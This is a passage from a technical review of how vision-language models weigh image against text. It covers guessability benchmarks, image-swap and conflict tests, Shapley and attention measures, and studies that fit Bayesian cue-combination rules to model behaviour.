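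A partial remedy is to record the probability of each answer along with the answer. A model might give the right answer a probability of 0.9 with a sharp image and 0.55 with part of it covered, and accuracy would not change. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) found such cases in open VLMs, where the final answer stayed the same after visual detail was lost but its probability fell.

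### What a high score without the picture shows

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, 70 of which can be answered from the wording alone. One model never uses the image and gets those 70 right with or without it. A second model always answers from the image when it has one, but it often misreads images, so it also gets 70 right. Without the image, it answers from the wording and again gets 70 right. Both models have a mirage score of 100%, even though only the second uses the image.

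High accuracy without a channel therefore shows that a model can pass the test without it, but not that the model ignores the channel when it's present. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and explicitly don't claim that models never use images. Elsewhere, though, they call the accuracy without images the "non-visual component" of a model's performance and compare it with what the images add. This split assumes that a model answers the guessable questions the same way with or without a picture, which removing the images can't establish.

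A large drop in accuracy when the image is removed is much more informative than a small one. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested six open models on a benchmark. Their accuracy on the basic questions was 40% to 69% with the image and 5% to 9% without it. Guessing can't explain a gap that large, so the models must have used the images.

Since guessability belongs mainly to the test, it makes sense to measure it separately. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose the Prior Harnessing Index, or PHI:

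PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | empty prompt)

The empty prompt is a bare request such as "What is the answer?". If the question text raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the PHI is log 4, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. For the small VLM Ovis2.5-2B, the average PHI was 1.20 on the college-level benchmark MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, where the question text alone made the correct answer less likely. The index depends on which model supplies the probabilities, so a stronger language model may detect clues that Ovis did not.

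A model may not need the question either. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark for VLMs, includes one test without the image and another without the question. In the second test, the model still has the image and any answer options. If it does well, the options reveal too much about the correct answer.

### Filtering out the guessable questions

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for existing benchmarks. Every model in the comparison first answers all the questions without images. The researchers then delete each question that at least one model got right, and test the models with images on the rest. They can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions, plus the benchmark's training set if there is one, and delete any remaining questions that model can answer.

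With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro as the candidates, this removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on it fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. MMMU-Pro shrank from 1,730 questions to 428, but GPT-5.1's score fell only from 76.0% to 67.1%. Gemini-2.5-Pro went from eight points behind GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro to one point ahead.

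A correct answer on the filtered set is fairly good evidence that the image changed the outcome, since every candidate model got that question wrong without it. It isn't conclusive because the models sampled their answers with some randomness and might have answered differently on a second try.

The main objection to the filter is that its result depends on which models are used. Adding a fourth model would remove more questions, including some that it guesses correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently and at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 58% of them (1 − 0.75³). A filter of this kind would therefore remove more than half of a sound benchmark, so the 75% removed from MMMU-Pro greatly overstates how much of it is defective.

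The filter also puts its own candidates at a disadvantage. A candidate that ignored images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on the remaining questions by construction, while an outside model that guessed at random would score 25%. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered scores depend on the candidate models, and they warn against treating the scores as absolute or comparing them with those of outside models. B-Clean makes comparisons among its candidates fairer, but it provides little information about the deleted questions, where a model may well have been using the image.

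### Swapping pictures between examples

Swapping each image for one that supports a different answer distinguishes the two models with the mirage score of 100%. The model that ignores the images will give the same answers as before, while the one that depends on them will change its answers.

*Perceptual Score* (2021) describes a simple version, which shuffles one channel at random among the examples of a test set:

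perceptual score = accuracy on the original examples − average accuracy after shuffling

Randomly shuffling the pictures keeps every picture real, so the model doesn't have to cope with a blank input, but it can understate how much the model uses them. Suppose a model reads every picture perfectly and answers a set of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". After a shuffle, about half the new pictures support the same answer as the old ones, so accuracy falls only from 100% to 50%. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that swaps within a class and swaps between classes can change the score in opposite directions and cancel out, and it proposes scoring them separately. In the example, swaps between classes alone would take accuracy from 100% to zero.

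*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) used such swaps on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, replacing each X-ray with one for which the correct answer was the opposite. One model answered "yes" regardless of the image. Another model's answers changed with the image, but not in line with the correct answers. Four others did use the image, but for about half of the questions they had originally answered correctly, they gave the same answer after the swap, when it was wrong.

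Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed most of this. A medical model that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the systems that had the images. On the questions where every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, and a program that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. Swapping inputs reveals when a model always gives the same answer.

If a model gives the same answer for two different pictures, it may be neglecting the image, or it may be unable to perceive the difference. The researcher needs to check separately that the model can tell the pictures apart.

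### Testing whether the channels work together

Sometimes a model uses both channels but never combines them. It adds a score for the text to a score for the picture, so the text can't change what the picture means. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test for this with a method called EMAP, short for empirical multimodally-additive projection. They pair every text in the test set with every picture, record the model's score for each pair, and calculate the closest set of scores that a purely additive model could give:

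additive score = average for this text + average for this picture − overall average

The worked example has three texts and three pictures. A positive score means "yes", and the pairs that belong together lie on the diagonal.

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
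| Average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For the first real pair, the additive score is −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8, compared with the model's score of −1.3. The other two pairs have additive scores of 2.1 and 0.5, compared with the model's 3.0 and 0.7. All three additive scores have the same sign as the model's, so the additive version makes the same decisions and has the same accuracy.

The model does use the pictures, since picture 2 turns a "no" into a "yes" in the first row. EMAP detects whether accuracy depends on combining the channels, and a model can rely heavily on both without combining them. A model that ignores pictures completely is also unchanged by the projection. To look for neglect in the same table, one can read along each row and check whether the score changes when only the picture does.

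Hessel and Lee found large drops on two benchmarks balanced so that neither text nor image alone would suffice. The accuracy of LXMERT, an early VLM, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on one and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other. The best model's performance barely changed on six of seven tasks built from social media posts. A better model might still gain from combining text and image on those six tasks, so the result doesn't show that combining them is unnecessary.

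For two yes-or-no inputs, an additive model can represent 14 of the 16 possible rules. The exceptions are exclusive-or (the two-coin example) and its opposite. With three yes-or-no features per channel, Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random rules and found none that an additive model fitted perfectly. A robot that must find whichever object an instruction names has to combine its channels in a way that an additive model can't, so EMAP is a useful check there. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of examples, so 500 examples take 250,000 runs.

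### Setting channels in conflict

A conflict test gives the model two channels that support different answers and counts how often it follows each. *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,026 such questions at three levels. The first pairs an unusual picture with a neutral question, so only the model's expectations conflict with the picture. The second pairs an ordinary picture with a prompt that states something false about it. The third pairs an unusual picture with a prompt that supports the usual expectation.

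They count correct answers and answers that fall for the text. Resistance is one minus the share that fall for the text, and the Visual Robustness Score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and resistance:

VRS = 2 × accuracy × resistance / (accuracy + resistance)

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, follows the text on 30 and makes some other error on 10, its accuracy is 0.6, its resistance is 0.7 and its VRS is 0.65. A model with 50 correct answers, 9 that follow the text and 41 other errors also has a VRS of 0.65. The first model's errors come mostly from following the text, while the second's come mostly from misreading the image. It is better to report all three counts, along with how often the text won among the answers that followed either channel, which is 33% for the first model and 15% for the second.

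The levels are hard to compare. GPT-5.1 scored 77.5% on multiple-choice questions at the first level and 83.1% at the second. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies strongly on explicit instructions. A simpler explanation is that the second level uses ordinary pictures, where the model's expectations support the right answer.

A conflict test measures only which channel dominates, and that dominance may be justified. As in studies of people, the researcher also needs trials with each channel alone and trials in which one channel gradually gets worse.

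### Dividing the credit for an answer

MM-SHAP measures each channel's share of the influence on a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. It uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the pieces of input, such as words and image patches, and the payout is the model's output, such as the probability that a caption fits a picture.

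For n pieces, let val(S) be the output when the model can see only the set S and everything else is masked. The Shapley value of piece j is

φ(j) = sum over all S without j of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [val(S plus j) − val(S)]

The factor with the factorials makes this the average effect of revealing piece j, taken over every order in which one could reveal the pieces. The share for text is then

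T-SHAP = sum of |φ| over text pieces / sum of |φ| over all pieces

Suppose the input has one word and one image patch. The output is 0.2 with both masked, 0.6 with only the word, 0.3 with only the patch, and 0.9 with both. Revealing the word first adds 0.4 and revealing it second adds 0.6, for an average of 0.5. The patch adds 0.1 or 0.3, for an average of 0.2. The text share is 0.5/0.7, or 71%.

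Real inputs produce too many sets to try them all, so Parcalabescu and Frank take a random sample. They mask words with a placeholder and black out patches of the image, usually 16. Averaged over caption tests, the text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and 56% to 62% for four versions of ALBEF. These results count against the belief that every VLM leans towards text.

A share doesn't measure how much the inputs matter in total. If both effects in the example were a hundred times smaller, the text share would still be 71%, although neither channel would have any practical influence. A share also doesn't measure how well a model uses a channel. On counting questions designed to catch a habit of preferring small numbers, LXMERT's accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 69.2% on questions where small numbers were correct. Its text share barely moved, from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and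 Frank see this stability as a strength, since the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy, but a developer watching only the text share would have missed the gap in accuracy.

Different measures can give conflicting results for the same model. For LXMERT on questions about pictures, Parcalabescu and Frank report a perceptual score of 32.5 for the image and 41.6 for the text, which suggests text matters more. Their own measure gives a text share of 51.5%, which is almost even. Accuracy was 31% without the image and 8% without the question, but they note that this gap reflects the task more than the model, because a phrase like "how many" narrows down the answer.

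### Attention weights and internal probes

Attention weights are tempting because the network calculates them anyway. Jung, Jang and Chung (2025), in *AVCD*, define the dominance of a channel M in a model for video, sound and text as

D(M) = average over layers of (sum of the attention from the last token to the tokens of M)

If the last token gives 20 word tokens a weight of 0.02 each and 500 image tokens a weight of 0.0004 each, the text has a total attention score of 0.4 and the image 0.2. Jung and colleagues describe attention as a direct measure of a channel's influence and use it to decide which channels to mask in a method for reducing false descriptions. The method improved accuracy on a test of such errors, so the score may be a useful rule of thumb.

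Attention weight is weak evidence that a model uses a channel. A token's effect on the answer also depends on what the token contains and what later layers do with it. Parcalabescu and Frank compare this to a pinch of salt, which is a small part of a dish but changes the taste a great deal. Attention weight also doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the answer. Information may travel indirectly too, as it can in the robot policy π0.5. The last token can then get the picture's content from word tokens while giving the image tokens almost no weight.

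In an example from *The Cost of Language* (2026), replacing the text that followed the images raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to the images in one layer from 3.63% to 11.09%, but the model gave the same wrong answer. This is a single question, but *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) also warns that masking a picture region with high attention may leave the prediction unchanged. Whether attention explains a model's predictions isn't fully settled. According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Jain and Wallace found that altering attention often had little effect on a text classifier's predictions, but Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this does not completely rule out attention as an explanation.

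Intervening on the network gives more convincing evidence. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) runs a model on the same picture twice, once with a misleading question and once with a neutral one. It then copies the output of one attention head, a small unit within a layer, from the neutral run into the misleading one. If the false answer becomes less likely, that head had been pushing the model towards it. After finding heads in a similar way, *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) also raises their attention to one channel and lowers it for the other, to test whether the model's answers change accordingly.

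A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the answer depends on it. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that they could read the visual evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers of three VLMs, although it had little effect on the output until the final layers. This is strong evidence that the information is readable, but it doesn't settle whether the models' answers depend on it.

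Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes to detect neglect, and the best reached 98% accuracy on one benchmark. They labelled an answer as image-free if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image. The most successful probes used the difference between the network's internal states with and without the image. Similar answers tend to come from similar states, so the definition of the labels may explain much of the probes' success. The researchers call their evidence correlational and leave the causal test to later work.

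### A minimal test protocol

A developer can check all three conditions with a few hundred pairs of examples. The steps below are for a picture, but they work equally well for a sound track or an instruction.

1. **Need.** Collect examples from the situations in which people will use the model, and arrange them in pairs that differ only in the picture and have different correct answers. A system that can't see the picture has no basis for telling the two apart, so the pairs guarantee need. Then run the strongest available text-only model on the ordinary test set, along with a program that always gives the most common answer, to find out how much of that test depends on the picture.

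2. **Readability.** Ask the model directly about the detail that differs, with wording that gives no hint. If it fails, train a simple classifier on the encoder's features. If that fails too, train the same encoder on pictures alone, which tests readability in the loose sense. Set aside the pairs that fail every check, because they reflect poor perception.

3. **Influence.** Swap the pictures within each remaining pair and leave everything else alone. Count how often the answer changes and how often it changes to the new correct answer, and record the probabilities as well. As controls, run the same input twice and swap in a different picture that supports the same answer.

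4. **Need, when a channel is unreliable.** Blur the picture in steps, and separately make the text less informative. If the model relies less on whichever channel gets worse, the down-weighting may be justified. If nothing shifts, the model probably has a fixed preference.

Suppose 270 of 300 pairs pass the readability check. If swapping the picture changes the answer in 10% of those pairs, and rerunning the model on the same input changes it in 5%, the model neglects the picture on these questions. If the swap changes 90% of the answers but only half of the new answers are correct, the picture strongly influences the answers and the developer should look for a different fault.

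## What vision-language models do when text and image disagree

When text and an image support different answers, a VLM can follow one of them, compromise between them or point out the contradiction. Some studies only counted how often models followed each source, and they reached opposite conclusions. Others used the cue-conflict method from perception research, which also measures each source alone. Those measurements explain much of the disagreement among the studies, but not all of it.

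### Blind faith in text

The best-known claim is that VLMs have "blind faith in text". *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, maths problems and websites. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and a similar one that supported a wrong answer. The website questions asked models to name the brand, and the text was the page's HTML. The false version contained another company's name, as it might on a phishing site.

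Each model received a question, the picture and one of the texts, along with a warning that the text might be wrong. Deng and colleagues looked only at cases in which the model's answer from the text alone differed from its answer from the picture alone. Among final answers that matched either of these, they calculated the share that matched the text. With false texts, the shares for five of the ten models were as follows.

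| Model | Photographs | Documents | Maths | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 52% | 80% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |

False descriptions cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs from 79% to 29%, while Claude Sonnet's stayed at about 67%. All ten models tested date from 2024, and even then "blind faith" in text described the open models and cheaper commercial ones much better than the best commercial ones. Larger size helped somewhat, as the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT followed false text on photographs 68% of the time, compared with 86% for the smallest version.

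Following the text was not always a mistake in this test. About half the descriptions were true, while LLaVA-NeXT-7B's own readings of the pictures were right 79% of the time on photographs but only 36% of the time on maths problems. Relying on the picture was clearly better for photographs, but on maths problems a model that can't tell true descriptions from false ones would be right more often if it followed the text.

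Putting the text before the picture made Phi-3.5 follow the text more, although the order has no bearing on which source is right. Asking Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered the text's share only from 16.8% to 14.2%. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) describes a more direct method. It computes the difference between a model's internal states under two such requests, then adds that difference to the model's internal states while it answers.

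"Blind" is probably too strong a word for the models' faith in text. When a model was confident from the picture alone and unsure from the text alone, it tended to follow the picture. When it was confident from the text and unsure from the picture, it tended to follow the text.

### Tasks where the picture wins

*Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) tested five VLMs on problems presented as both text and a picture, with the text altered so that the two had different answers. It subtracted the percentage of answers that followed the text from the percentage that followed the picture, counting only problems that the model had solved when the two agreed. The difference ranged from +56.8 points, a strong preference for the picture, to −74.4 points, a strong preference for the text.

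Much of that range came from differences in how hard the problems were. In one task, models had to decide whether two points in a network were connected, using a drawing of the network and a table of ones and zeros that listed its connections. Models mostly followed the table when there were few connections, but most relied entirely on the drawing when there were 32 or more. In another task, they had to find the roots of a polynomial, the values at which it equals zero. They used the formula when the graph was a straight line, and increasingly used the graph for quadratics and above. This is sensible, because the graphs marked the roots in red, so a model could read them off instead of doing the algebra.

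Difficulty doesn't fully explain which input a model favours. On whether a function was convex, all five models favoured the text overall. On descriptions of where objects stood in a photograph, GPT-4o favoured the image and the other four favoured the text.

Some newer models strongly favor pictures. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that accept text, images and sound. Each of the 1,000 examples combined a sentence, a picture and a sound clip, each from a different category, such as animals, vehicles or musical instruments. The model had to choose which of three labels best described what the example was mainly about. Eight of the ten models chose the picture's label more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 72% of the time and the sentence's label 7% of the time. Every model chose the sound's label less than 21% of the time. When the examples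 had only a sentence and a picture, all ten models preferred the picture.

Yan and colleagues call this a paradigm shift away from text dominance, but the tests differ as much as the models do. Each question in the earlier test of false descriptions had a right answer, whereas here it isn't a mistake to choose the picture's label. A person shown a photograph of a bus with the sentence "the bird is squawking" might reasonably say that the example is mainly about a bus. The choice rates also combine the effects of how clear each source is, how the question directs attention and how much weight the model gives to each kind of evidence.

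### Estimating a distance or a position

One way to separate these is to ask for a number, because the model's errors on each source alone then show how reliable that source is. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) introduced BayesBench, which has four such tasks. Three come as text, as a picture or as both: finding a marker's position on a line, comparing the lengths of two lines, and estimating the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. The fourth, estimating how long a conversation lasted, uses text only. In the combined trials the text and picture describe the same thing, so there is no deliberate conflict. The paper compares nine models' errors on these trials with the errors of a reliability-weighted average of each model's text-only and picture-only answers.

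GPT-5 Mini did poorly on this comparison although it was one of the most accurate models. On the path task, where an error of 1 corresponds to always guessing the middle of the range, its error was 0.01 from text and 0.2 from pictures. If the two errors are independent and neither is biased, the picture should get a weight of

(1/0.2²) / (1/0.2² + 1/0.01²) = 25 / 10,025 = 0.0025

The best strategy here is nearly to ignore the picture. Giving it a weight of even 0.1 would more than double the error, from 0.01 to 0.022. The picture still influenced GPT-5 Mini's combined answers, making them worse than they should have been. The model relied too much on a poor cue when it had a nearly perfect one, although Ma and colleagues describe this as a failure to integrate visual cues efficiently, which sounds like neglect. Weak vision doesn't explain the result either, because GPT-5 Mini read the pictures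 of the paths better than any other model did.

Llama-4 Maverick did better than the weighted average of its separate answers from the text and the image. No simple weighted combination of the two finished answers can beat that average, but a model that receives both inputs together can, because it can use one to interpret the other.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether models adjusted in the direction a Bayesian observer would. For instance, they blurred the pictures or gave the models a longer history of earlier trials, then checked whether the models relied more on the usual range of values. GPT-5 Mini scored highest, with about 12 out of 15. The score counts only the direction of each adjustment, so a model can score well while adjusting by the wrong amount. One of the five changes was an instruction to behave like a Bayesian observer, so a model's response to it is weak evidence of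 spontaneous behaviour.

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) showed six open VLMs a red marker on a line numbered from 0 to 1 and gave them a sentence about its position. The marker had six levels, from a sharp dot to a wide, noisy blob, and the sentence had six, from an exact value to an interval half as long as the line, making 36 combinations. On conflict trials, the positions given by the picture and the sentence differed by 0.05 or 0.10. Xie and Alanwar used the models' answers to estimate how much weight the picture received, as Ernst and Banks did in their experiment on sight and touch.

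All six models gave the picture more weight when it deserved more, but none adjusted as much as it should have. If a model's observed weight is plotted against the ideal observer's weight across the 36 combinations, a slope of 1 means that the model adjusts by the right amount. The slopes ranged from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

These figures depend on how the ideal is defined. Suppose the sentence puts the marker between 0.4 and 0.6, and a sharp picture shows it at 0.57. Read literally, the sentence fits every point in that interval equally well, so the best answer stays at about 0.57. If the interval is instead treated as a bell curve centred on 0.5, the best answer moves towards the middle. Against this second, more forgiving standard, the slopes range from 0.23 to 0.99, and two models come very close to the ideal. The literal reading suits the wording better, but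 it is fairly natural to assume that people who give an interval mean that the midpoint is most likely.

Between 39% and 78% of answers, depending on the model, were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. An average picture weight of 0.3 could therefore come from a model that takes its answer from the sentence on most trials and from the picture on the rest, rather than combining the two each time. A model that switches this way misses the gain in precision that people get from combining sight and touch.

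The weight given to the picture also fell sharply when the picture was hard to read. After Xie and Alanwar removed the numbered scale, five of the models gave the picture an average weight of 0.00 to 0.07, where the ideal observer would have given it 0.02 to 0.20. The picture still held a little information in these trials, which some models ignored. In contrast, Qwen3-VL-32B gave a clean picture a weight of 0.70 even when the sentence stated the exact position.

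### A purple banana with and without its name

Text and image can also conflict when the text is not false but leads a model to expect something the picture contradicts. In a second experiment, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, put a box around each, and asked either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?". The photograph is the same for both questions, so any difference in the answers comes from the noun.

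With clear photographs, naming an object that has a usual colour lowered the probability of the colour shown by 0.04 to 0.09 across the six models. Naming objects with no usual colour, such as cars and umbrellas, either made no difference or raised that probability by up to 0.09. For a purple banana, the name therefore shifts the answer modestly towards yellow, but the models still reported the altered colour on 64% to 79% of the clear photographs.

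As the colours faded, the pull grew in five of the six models. It rose from 6–12% to 10–36% by the fourth of the eight levels of clarity, measured as a share of the probability that the model gave to the visible colour when the object had no name. A Bayesian observer would also rely more on expectation as the picture got worse. Xie and Alanwar could not establish whether the size of the shift was right, because their Bayesian prediction was off by as much as 0.32 even for objects with no usual colour, where expectation should play no part.

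A sentence can create an expectation too. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked VLMs to fill in a missing word, as in "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, but the sentence alone makes "volleyball" more likely. In some cases, a model guessed wrongly from the sentence alone and kept the same guess after seeing the picture. In 64% to 93% of those cases, depending on the model, it correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the correct activity was in the picture.

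This resembles the blue banana case, but the evidence is weaker. The correct answer to every question about what was really in the picture was "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would get them all right. When asked about false pairings, such as whether the women were playing volleyball, the models correctly said "no" in only 16% to 30% of the same cases. Some of the apparent recognition is therefore probably a tendency to say yes.

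### Adding up text, image and expectation

Barua and colleagues set out to predict which source a VLM will follow, using measurements of each source alone. In their conflicts between a passage and an image, neither answer counts as correct. They describe a model's preference by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities:

log-odds = log [P(text's answer) / P(image's answer)]

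At zero, the two answers are equally probable. At +3, the text's answer has a probability of 95%, and at −1.5, the image's answer has a probability of 82%.

If the text and image are independent evidence about the answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by one factor for the text and another for the image. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the answer's log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the logarithm of each factor.

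To find the terms, Barua and colleagues give the model the question alone, the question with the text, the question with the image, and the question with both. The question alone yields the prior, π0, which is the model's preference between the two answers before it has any evidence. The text evidence, eT, is the log-odds with the text minus π0. The image evidence, eV, is the log-odds with the image minus π0, and it is usually negative because the image supports the other answer. A model that gave both kinds of evidence full weight would reach a total of eT + eV + π0. The full rule lets the weights differ:

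log-odds with both = βT × eT + βV × eV + π0

The weights βT and βV are the same for every example in a data set. Blurring an image brings eV closer to zero, because a blurred image shifts the model's preference less, but it doesn't change βV. In the human weighting formula, by contrast, reliability determines the weight.

Suppose that the text evidence is +3, the image evidence is −1.5 and the prior is 0. The model gives text evidence a weight of 0.6 and image evidence a weight of 1. Then

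log-odds with both = 0.6 × 3 + 1 × (−1.5) + 0 = 1.8 − 1.5 = +0.3

The model gives the text's answer a probability of 57%, so it favors the text even though it weights the image more heavily. If both weights were 1, the total would be +1.5 and the probability 82%. The heavier weight on the image lowers that probability considerably, but not enough to overcome text evidence that is twice as strong as the image evidence. If a few garbled words cut the text evidence from 3 to 2, the total becomes −0.3 and the model favors the image's answer, with no change in the weights.

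### How well the rule predicts

Barua and colleagues tested the rule on four small open VLMs with 2,765 examples. They degraded the images with six levels of blur and the texts with six levels of word replacement. To test fairly whether evidence adds up, they fitted the weights using only conditions in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the log-odds for new examples in which both were.

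They also tried rules based on different assumptions. The table gives R², the share of the variation in log-odds that each rule accounts for, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add both, each with a weight of 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
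| Add both, with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Fitted weights plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Following the more confident source did poorly, which counts against the idea that a VLM relies on one source and discards the rest. Fitting separate weights mattered a great deal, but adding the interaction, which lets the strength of the image change the influence of the text, gained almost nothing. In a separate comparison, even a random forest, which can capture almost any pattern in the same measurements, improved on the simple rule by at most 0.015.

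If the weights describe something stable about a model, they should also work for other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the passages to be progressively vaguer. A sentence about a skier whose skis were clearly labeled Rossignol became one about faint lettering, then one about a well-known French brand, and finally one with no information about the brand. They measured the evidence again but kept the old weights. For each of the four models, the old weights gave an R² within 0.021 of that from newly fitted weights.

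The rule held up about as well in three larger models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, though these are still small by current standards. The test also compares the probabilities a model assigns to two supplied answers, and ordinary users don't ask questions that way. When the models reasoned briefly and chose between the same answers in a multiple-choice format, their choices matched the sign of the log-odds 75% to 82% of the time. These figures exclude the 20% to 25% of cases in which a model changed its answer when the two options swapped letters.

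The success of an additive rule is compatible with the many copied midpoints in the marker experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Barua and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind an answer, whereas Xie and Alanwar recorded the answer itself, at a setting that always picks the most probable next token. At that setting, a model whose probabilities blend text and image, leaning 60–40 towards the sentence's number, could still copy that number every time.

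### Why text and image can both seem dominant

With clear inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence across all models and question sets. This is partly because the test's passages state their answers outright, while the model has to work out the other answer from the image. Many of the passages came from the test that gave rise to the phrase "blind faith in text", so stronger text evidence may explain much of the finding that phrase describes.

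Vision-language models often give text evidence less weight than image evidence. In Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, text had 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of images. This ratio was between 0.96 and 1.27 for Gemma 3, and between 1.06 and 1.45 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The ratios above 1 are less certain, because most of them shrank, and some fell below 1, when Barua and colleagues fitted the weighting rule to averages instead of individual examples.

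Qwen3.5-4B can favour either source. The table gives the average absolute strength of the evidence on clear inputs, before and after multiplying by the model's weights.

| Questions about | Text evidence | Image evidence | Weighted text | Weighted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Photographs | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Real-world scenes | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

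The model weights images more heavily in all three rows. On scanned documents, this gives the two sources about equal influence, with a slight lean towards the image. In real-world scenes, the model gets much less information from the images, so it follows the text. A study would therefore have found image dominance if it used only documents and text dominance if it used only real-world scenes.

The same reasoning may explain why models turn to the picture as written problems get harder. A long formula gives a model weaker evidence than a short one, so the model can follow the picture even if the weights stay the same. Alternatively, the weights may change with difficulty. Barua and colleagues point out that measuring both kinds of evidence at each level of difficulty would show which explanation is right. They did not test any models that accept sound, so their explanation for the strong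 picture preference in those models is plausible but unproven.

Another objection concerns how the rule separates evidence from bias. It measures text evidence by how far a passage moves the model, which may be much further than the passage should. Suppose a VLM assigns 99% probability to any sentence it reads. With an even prior, its text evidence would be about +4.6 for every passage, true or false, and its text weight could still be exactly 1. Under the rule, this model has no bias towards text, even though "blind faith" describes it well. The fitted weights show whether a model treats text differently once an image is present. Testing whether it was right to rely on the text that much in the first place requires sources with known error rates, as in the marker experiment.

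Even so, the results suggest that neglect is not the usual reason models follow the text. In the four main models, image evidence had a weight between 0.59 and 0.93 on examples where the models often followed the text. The image still influenced their answers, but the text influenced them more, and making the image clearer or the passage vaguer can reverse the result.

### Compared with people

Vision-language models resemble people in how they combine sources. They shift gradually towards the clearer one, and simple rules with a few fixed weights predict much of what they do. People also have individual leanings towards one sense, which is why researchers have added bias terms to models of human perception.

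The models' main shortcoming is that they adjust too little. People in Ernst and Banks's experiment adjusted about as much as the formula predicted. By the stricter standard, the best of the six VLMs in the marker experiment made 82% of the adjustment it should have, and the worst made 11%. The order of the text and picture also affects at least one model. Barua and colleagues always put the image first, so the weights they measured might differ somewhat if the text came first.

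These experiments haven't shown that VLMs can infer that two sources are unrelated, as people do when a light and a sound are far apart. To test for this, researchers would have to widen the conflict step by step and check whether the weaker source's influence first grows and then disappears. In the marker experiment, the gap never exceeded a tenth of the line, and the prompt stated that both sources described the same marker. The additive rule has no term for the probability that the sources are unrelated.

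There are some hints that models can do part of this. Deng and colleagues also tried passages from unrelated Wikipedia articles, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered questions about photographs as accurately with the passages as without them. This is an easy case because the passages contain no competing answer. When they chose passages that shared words with the question, Molmo-7B-D sometimes followed the text even though the text contained nothing useful.

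Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked models to answer "mismatch" if the text and picture contradicted each other. Half of the pairs did, so a model that never reported a mismatch could score 50%. GPT-4o scored between 68% and 87% on the five tasks. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 76% on descriptions of photographs but only 50% to 62% on the maths and science problems. A model that notices a contradiction still has to work out its cause. If a caption contains a mistake, the rest of it is still useful, but if it belongs to a different photograph, the model should ignore all of it. A model can't indicate which is the case on a test that offers only the text's answer and the image's answer.

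## Why training leaves a channel unused

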